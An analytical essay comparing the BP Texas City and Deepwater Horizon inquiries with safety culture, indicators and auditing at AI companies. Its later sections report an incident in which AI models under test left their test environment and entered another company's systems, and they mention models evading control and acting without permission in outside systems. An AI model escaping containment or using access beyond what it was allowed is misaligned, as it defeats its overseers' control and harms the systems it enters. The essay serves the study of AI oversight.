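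Counting more frequent events, such as leaks, near misses and late inspections, gives more information, but only if the records are honest and consistent. BP's data showed no overdue inspections at Cherry Point, in Washington state, for 2002. Yet BP's own auditors that year found 89 safety valves, 37 tanks and 81 pressure vessels there past their inspection dates. The refineries also counted overdue inspections differently. Toledo counted each point on a pipe where an inspector should have measured the wall's thickness, while Carson counted whole piping systems, so their totals were not directly comparable.

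Near misses are even harder to interpret. Cherry Point, where workers were most willing to raise concerns, reported about 295 a year. Carson reported 36 and Toledo 48. The Panel concluded that Carson and Toledo were probably missing or not reporting near misses, rather than having so many fewer of them. An outsider who took fewer reported near misses as a sign of safety would have ranked Cherry Point last of the three, even though it had the best reporting culture.

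### The Telos survey

BP had a much more direct warning about Texas City. In late 2004 the refinery's manager, Don Parus, hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, to study the site's safety culture because he wanted to know the "brutal facts". Telos surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 people and delivered its report in January 2005, two months before the explosion.

Workers described pressure to keep producing, too few staff and equipment that stayed dangerous after they complained. According to ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*, they ranked "making money" as management's highest priority and "people" as its lowest. Telos reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Its consultants told BP they had never seen such "intensity of worry" among the workers "closest to the valve".

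The workers also had an explanation for why managers cared more about personal safety. They thought an injury counted against whoever was in charge at the time, whereas the effects of neglected maintenance might appear after someone else had taken over. Their suspicion was reasonable, because the Panel counted eight managers at the refinery in six years.

Parus accepted the findings and presented them to senior refining executives in February. He was also trying to reverse a 25 per cent budget cut that BP's refining leadership had requested for 2005, and had persuaded it to restore less than half of the money. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, he summarised the Telos results for the refinery's supervisors. In the same summary, he reported that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever" and that the refinery had made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004.

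BP's executives had considered stepping in further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved, according to the company's head of health and safety for refining. They had another kind of evidence about the refinery, but they gave more weight to injury rates, which could not show the risk of an explosion.

The CSB and the Panel differed on how much underspending was to blame. The CSB concluded that cost-cutting in the 1990s, by BP and the refinery's previous owner, had left Texas City vulnerable to a catastrophe. For example, BP had cut the number of control-room operators covering the unit from two to one, and later gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. The Panel said it did not have enough information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety, but it found that the company had not always provided enough. The CSB's account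 is more useful here because the CSB investigated the particular decisions that preceded the explosion.

The Telos survey is the best evidence in either inquiry that someone can measure a dangerous culture before a disaster. It found fear, production pressure and neglected equipment, but it did not predict which unit would fail. In June 2004 another consultancy had told BP that the culture at Toledo put production before safety, but Toledo had no comparable explosion in the years the Panel studied. Two reports can't show how often such warnings are false alarms. BP released the Telos report only after the explosion, so outsiders did not have it when it might have helped.

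### The recommendations and what followed

The Panel made ten recommendations. It wanted BP's leaders to give process safety the kind of attention they already gave personal safety, with clear targets, expert staff and managers who answered for the results. It also asked for better audits and for workers to be able to report problems without fear. BP was to track leading and lagging indicators and help the industry agree on a common set. The board was to hire an independent monitor for at least five years and report publicly on progress.

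BP appointed L. Duane Wilson, a retired oil executive and member of the Panel, as the monitor in 2007. He knew the findings well, but he was judging how well BP followed advice he had helped write, and he reported to BP's board.

OSHA was less satisfied with BP's progress. In 2005, BP had paid a $21 million fine and promised to correct the hazards OSHA had found at Texas City. In October 2009, OSHA proposed a further penalty of $87.4 million, a record at the time, alleging 270 failures to correct hazards as promised and 439 new wilful violations. BP disputed the charges, but in 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million over the alleged failures to correct hazards. The monitor was following management reforms at five refineries while OSHA was checking specific repairs at one, so BP could have made real progress on the reforms and still have fallen short on the repairs.

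The industry's new indicators came in 2010, when the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, published a standard called Recommended Practice 754. It divides process safety measures into four tiers:

| Tier | What companies count |
|---|---|
| 1 | The most serious leaks and other releases |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences |
| 3 | Near misses, such as a process going beyond its safe limits |
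| 4 | The condition of safeguards, such as overdue inspections |

This was an improvement on injury rates, since a company can no longer claim good process safety just because fewer people are slipping and falling. But the standard calls for industry-wide public reporting of only the first two tiers. The leading indicators, which would most help an outsider predict the next accident, are mainly for the company's own use.

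Some of the CSB's advice was much easier to check than whether managers had become more willing to hear bad news. For example, it had urged the industry to keep trailers away from dangerous equipment, since that was where people had died, and an inspector can see whether a trailer has moved. In a digest for the twentieth anniversary of the explosion, the CSB described a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, that had moved its contractors' trailers off the site years before its own explosion in 2018. By 2025 the agency had successfully closed 25 of its 26 Texas City recommendations, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025).

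### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The rig, Deepwater Horizon, exploded, and 11 workers died. Executives from BP and from Transocean, which owned and operated the rig, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury, meaning one serious enough to keep somebody off work. Hours before the blowout, the crew and BP's representatives had misread a pressure test that indicated the well was not sealed.

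Transocean later described 2010 as its best year for safety, based on its injury statistics, and awarded its executives safety bonuses. Like BP's executives in 2005, its leaders relied on a measure that barely reflected the risk of a blowout.

PBS (2010) argued, with some justification, that the Texas City investigations revealed a great deal about the company responsible for the spill, because they showed BP ignoring repeated warnings while it concentrated on costs and profits. But the blowout is not a test of the Baker Panel's recommendations, because the Panel had reviewed five refineries and no drilling operations, and most of the rig's crew did not work for BP. BP's refineries could have become much safer by 2010 without making the well any safer. A few years without a major accident at the refineries would not have shown that the recommendations had worked either, for the reason given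 in the worked example.

The blowout suggests that BP had not applied the lesson about injury rates throughout its business three years after the Panel published it. BP had similarly failed to apply the lesson of Grangemouth at Texas City.

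## How the inquiries are used in arguments about AI companies

Two papers apply the study of past disasters to AI companies at length, and neither names the Columbia Accident Investigation Board or the Baker Panel. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) builds on Diane Vaughan's concept, but its cases are the loss of Challenger, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer list that includes Challenger, Chernobyl, the 737 MAX and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

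Older AI writing also treats culture as a safety question. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts safety culture among the most important human factors in preventing an AI catastrophe. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses Boeing as its example of a company whose culture led to unsafe designs, even in an industry known for taking safety seriously.

This literature is indirectly linked to the two inquiries through people who worked on them. Vaughan worked for the Columbia Board, and Nancy Leveson, whose work on system safety informs both *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* and the paper by Kroll and colleagues, sat on the Baker Panel. If an AI paper reaches conclusions like those of the inquiries, this is partly because it draws on the same people, so the agreement is weak confirmation that the inquiries were right. Neither of the 2026 papers goes as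 far as comparing an AI company with BP.

### Quiet releases as evidence of safety

Barkett and colleagues find four conditions in the years before their three disasters: pressure to produce, reassurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakening outside oversight. They see all four in AI companies today. Reassurance from past success is the closest to NASA's reasoning about foam. When a model passes its safety tests and nothing terrible follows its release, they argue, people take this as proof that both the model and the tests were good enough. This makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next model, even though it is more capable.

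An accident-free record is arguably weaker evidence of safety for AI than it was for the shuttle, because the shuttle changed little from one flight to the next. Suppose a company's first model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and the risk doubles with each release. The company has about a 97 per cent chance of getting through five releases without a catastrophe, but the sixth carries a 3.2 per cent risk, slightly more than the first five combined. Nobody knows the real numbers, but if the risk is growing, a run of safe releases is weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

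Barkett and colleagues want companies to treat past releases as "precedent rather than proof" and to produce fresh evidence of safety for each generation of models. A company would release a model in stages and move to the next stage only with positive evidence that moving on was safe. The people with the power to stop a release would not answer to those who want to ship it, an arrangement close to the independent technical authority that the Columbia Board wanted for NASA.

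Barkett and colleagues concede that an AI company drifting towards disaster and one learning from experience can look alike from outside. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their safety policies, but both facts also fit organisations adapting to hard conditions. To tell the two apart, they propose collecting the successive versions of each company's safety policy and recording how they changed and what happened just before. If standards are eroding, the wording should become more permissive over time, and the changes should follow moves by competitors. If the company is learning, its thresholds should become more precise or stricter, and the changes should follow new information about safety.

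Some evidence for such a test already exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' published policies on assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft policy in February 2025 that set specific capability thresholds and promised that outsiders would test its safeguards. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. The final policy, published in August, omitted both the thresholds and the promise. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally in February 2026, though it explained why.

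The xAI sequence looks more like erosion than learning, but it is one case, and the company may have decided that its first thresholds were badly chosen. An explanation like Anthropic's doesn't prove that a change reflects learning, because NASA also documented its reasons for accepting foam loss. A clause in Anthropic's 2025 policy may be more telling. Under it, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival pressed ahead without equivalent ones. OpenAI's framework has a similar provision. Both tie a company's safety standard to its competitors' behaviour, which is the kind of wording the proposed test is meant to detect. Timing will still be hard to interpret under the test, since a rival's new model is both a competitive threat and new information about what AI can do.

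### Scores that improve while the danger remains

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers treat benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) as measures of safety. A model may score well on tests for bias, toxic language or alignment with human values, but the harm it does also depends on who uses it, what it is connected to and who can intervene. The paper does not mention BP, but a natural inference from it is that a rising benchmark score could mislead an AI company's directors as falling injury rates misled BP's.

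Two differences weaken the comparison between BP and AI companies. Slips and explosions at a refinery mostly have different causes, but a model's small and large failures might share one. For example, a model that ignores instructions in minor tasks may also ignore them in important ones. AI companies also test directly for severe dangers, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, while BP's injury rates measured nothing comparable. But these tests, like an inventory of a refinery's flammable liquid, show how much harm is possible, not whether the safeguards work.

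The four tiers that the American Petroleum Institute adopted in 2010 suggest what an AI company might count instead. The right-hand column is an illustration, not an existing standard.

| Tier | At a refinery | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The most serious releases | A model causes or enables severe harm |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A model acts without permission in outside systems and does limited damage |
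| 3 | Near misses | One safeguard fails and another stops the model |
| 4 | The condition of safeguards | Overdue safety tests, safeguards altered since the last test, safety objections that nobody has answered in writing |

Overdue tests would be the easiest of these to count, but only if companies set dates for them. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of improvements to an existing model. The South Korean company Naver promised one every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. But Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the 12 companies at 10 per cent or less on how often they committed to test.

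An indicator also has to affect decisions. Kroll and colleagues point to a practice that large technology companies use to keep services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure a service may suffer, and if it exceeds this "error budget", they can delay new features. They can usually override the rule, but companies deliberately make this difficult and require a written review. The practice works partly because an outage immediately loses a company money and damages its reputation. A small increase in the chance of a catastrophe does the company no harm until the catastrophe happens, so managers have less reason to keep to the budget.

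### What outsiders would need to see

The Baker Panel learned most about BP from logbooks, equipment and private conversations with workers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside auditors to have similar access to AI companies, including staff interviews, governance records and details of how the companies train their models and use their computing power. They warn that it is easy to audit "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". For example, an auditor might approve a company's main public chatbot and miss a riskier model that only its own staff use. Or the auditor might test a model correctly, but the company then connects it to new tools a week later.

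Their proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to achieve this. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It would give auditors more internal information and have them examine more of the organisation. Today's outside assessments concentrate on models and seldom examine safety culture. They are also voluntary, and the assessors depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and so have an interest in the demand for audits, but the weaknesses they describe are real.

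Access alone would not be enough. The US aviation regulator had legal authority over Boeing, but Barkett and colleagues report that Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. When the regulator's engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them. Expertise is another obstacle in AI because people learn to evaluate the most advanced models mainly by building them. An auditor who relies on the company's engineers to say which problems are serious is in the same position as NASA's senior reviewers before Challenger.

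Most current ratings rely on what companies publish, which falls well short of this kind of access. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less on risk culture. That criterion makes up less than 1 per cent of the overall score, so a company's risk culture barely affects its ranking.

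The chipmaker NVIDIA received the highest mark for risk culture, 75 per cent. The assessors said they gave this score because its framework explicitly mentions "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work of engineers, researchers, and product managers". The framework also describes training and open discussion to support this, and mentions safety drills and interviews in which engineers can describe early signs of danger.

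An outsider can learn from this that NVIDIA wrote a sensible paragraph, but not whether the drills took place, what the engineers said in the interviews or whether a manager ever delayed a product as a result. NVIDIA scored only 10 per cent for encouraging staff to speak up, because its framework mentions communication channels but no protection for those who use them. xAI earned 50 per cent for risk culture partly by saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. In the Telos survey at Texas City, workers answered a much more useful question, about the dangers in their own plant.

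Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They graded whether a commitment appears in a framework, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. A careful company that publishes little would score badly. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without the standard document describing a model and its test results, although the company had committed to sharing such results. Their employer, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Other ratings can differ sharply. Meta scored 21 per cent in this study but 5 per cent from AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks.

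California law may make published policies even less informative. The state can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make vague ones. Scoring policies on their wording encourages detailed promises instead, but neither incentive requires anyone to check what happens inside the company.

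### The Hugging Face incident

The closest AI counterpart to the Columbia and Texas City accidents came in July 2026, when AI models under test left their test environment and entered another company's systems. OpenAI published a report on the incident, *The Hugging Face Incident and the Road Ahead*, on 26 August. Barkett and colleagues cite the report as evidence that concern about models evading control is no longer hypothetical.

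The incident is good evidence that a safeguard failed, but on its own it is not evidence of normalization of deviance, because a single failure does not show whether people at the company had grown used to smaller ones. The Columbia Board needed old records and confidential interviews to determine whether that had happened at NASA.

OpenAI's report also differs from the two inquiries because the company wrote it itself. BP chose and paid for the Baker Panel but could not control its text, whereas a company that reports on itself decides what to examine and publish. Such a report can still be accurate and useful, especially about technical causes, which the company's engineers understand best. It deserves much less weight as evidence about culture unless outsiders could read internal messages, interview staff without managers present and publish conclusions the company disliked.

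### Where the comparison is weak

Hindsight is the most serious problem. Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases do not show how often such conditions lead to disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same conditions in every industry it covered, including healthcare and rail. They take this as support, but conditions that common are less useful as a warning. If 90 per cent of organisations that had a disaster showed these conditions, and so did 80 per cent of those that didn't, finding them at an AI company would raise the odds of a disaster by only an eighth.

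The conditions may not even be necessary. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the example of a mission that went ahead despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws, even though there was no competitive pressure. Comparing AI companies with organisations that do dangerous work and rarely have accidents would be a better guide. According to research that Kroll and colleagues summarise, such organisations tend to investigate small irregularities, value maintenance as much as novelty and make clear who is accountable for each decision. An outsider with enough access could look for these habits at an AI company before anything went wrong.

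AI failures are also harder to define than a damaged seal or a stuck valve. Engineers could measure the erosion on an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or just normal variation. Barkett and colleagues reply that this increases the danger, because people can't correct problems they can't see. That may be true, but the same uncertainty makes their theory harder to apply. NASA had a written rule against foam loss, so the Board could show how far the agency had moved from it. Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, which makes it difficult to show that a company has departed from its own standard.

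Practices borrowed from older industries can turn into ritual. Kroll and colleagues make this point about documentation and audits, which help only if people use them to make decisions. They give the example of appointing someone to argue against a plan, which had little effect in experiments when the others knew that the dissent was only a role. Ratings could also encourage companies to adopt practices without using them. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company could score 54 per cent by adopting the best provision from each of its peers, and it could do much of that by copying paragraphs.

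Kroll's paper also warns against treating culture like an operating system that a company can install. It argues that a good culture makes it easier to raise a concern, but that the concern changes the outcome only if the organisation has agreed beforehand to act on it. This is a strong objection to training courses and mission statements as remedies, but a weaker one to the Columbia Board's independent technical authority, because a company can create one on a particular date and an outsider can check whether it has.

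Finally, AI companies talk about their risks far more openly than NASA or BP did. Barkett and colleagues accept that AI companies employ substantial safety teams and that several of these companies are among the most prominent sources of warnings about AI. They argue that awareness does not protect an organisation whose incentives stay the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. BP's history supports their argument, because the company acknowledged after Grangemouth that injury rates could mislead and then relied on them at Texas City.

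The openness still gives outsiders more evidence. Former OpenAI employees such as Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders have publicly criticised the company's approach to safety, and Saunders gave written testimony to the US Senate in 2024. Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing such accounts with the dates of policy changes and competitors' releases. However, people who resign over safety are not a representative sample of a company's staff. The Telos survey reached people who were still working at Texas City. A similar anonymous survey at an AI company would be better evidence than the company's published policy or the testimony of former staff, provided the company could not withhold the results.
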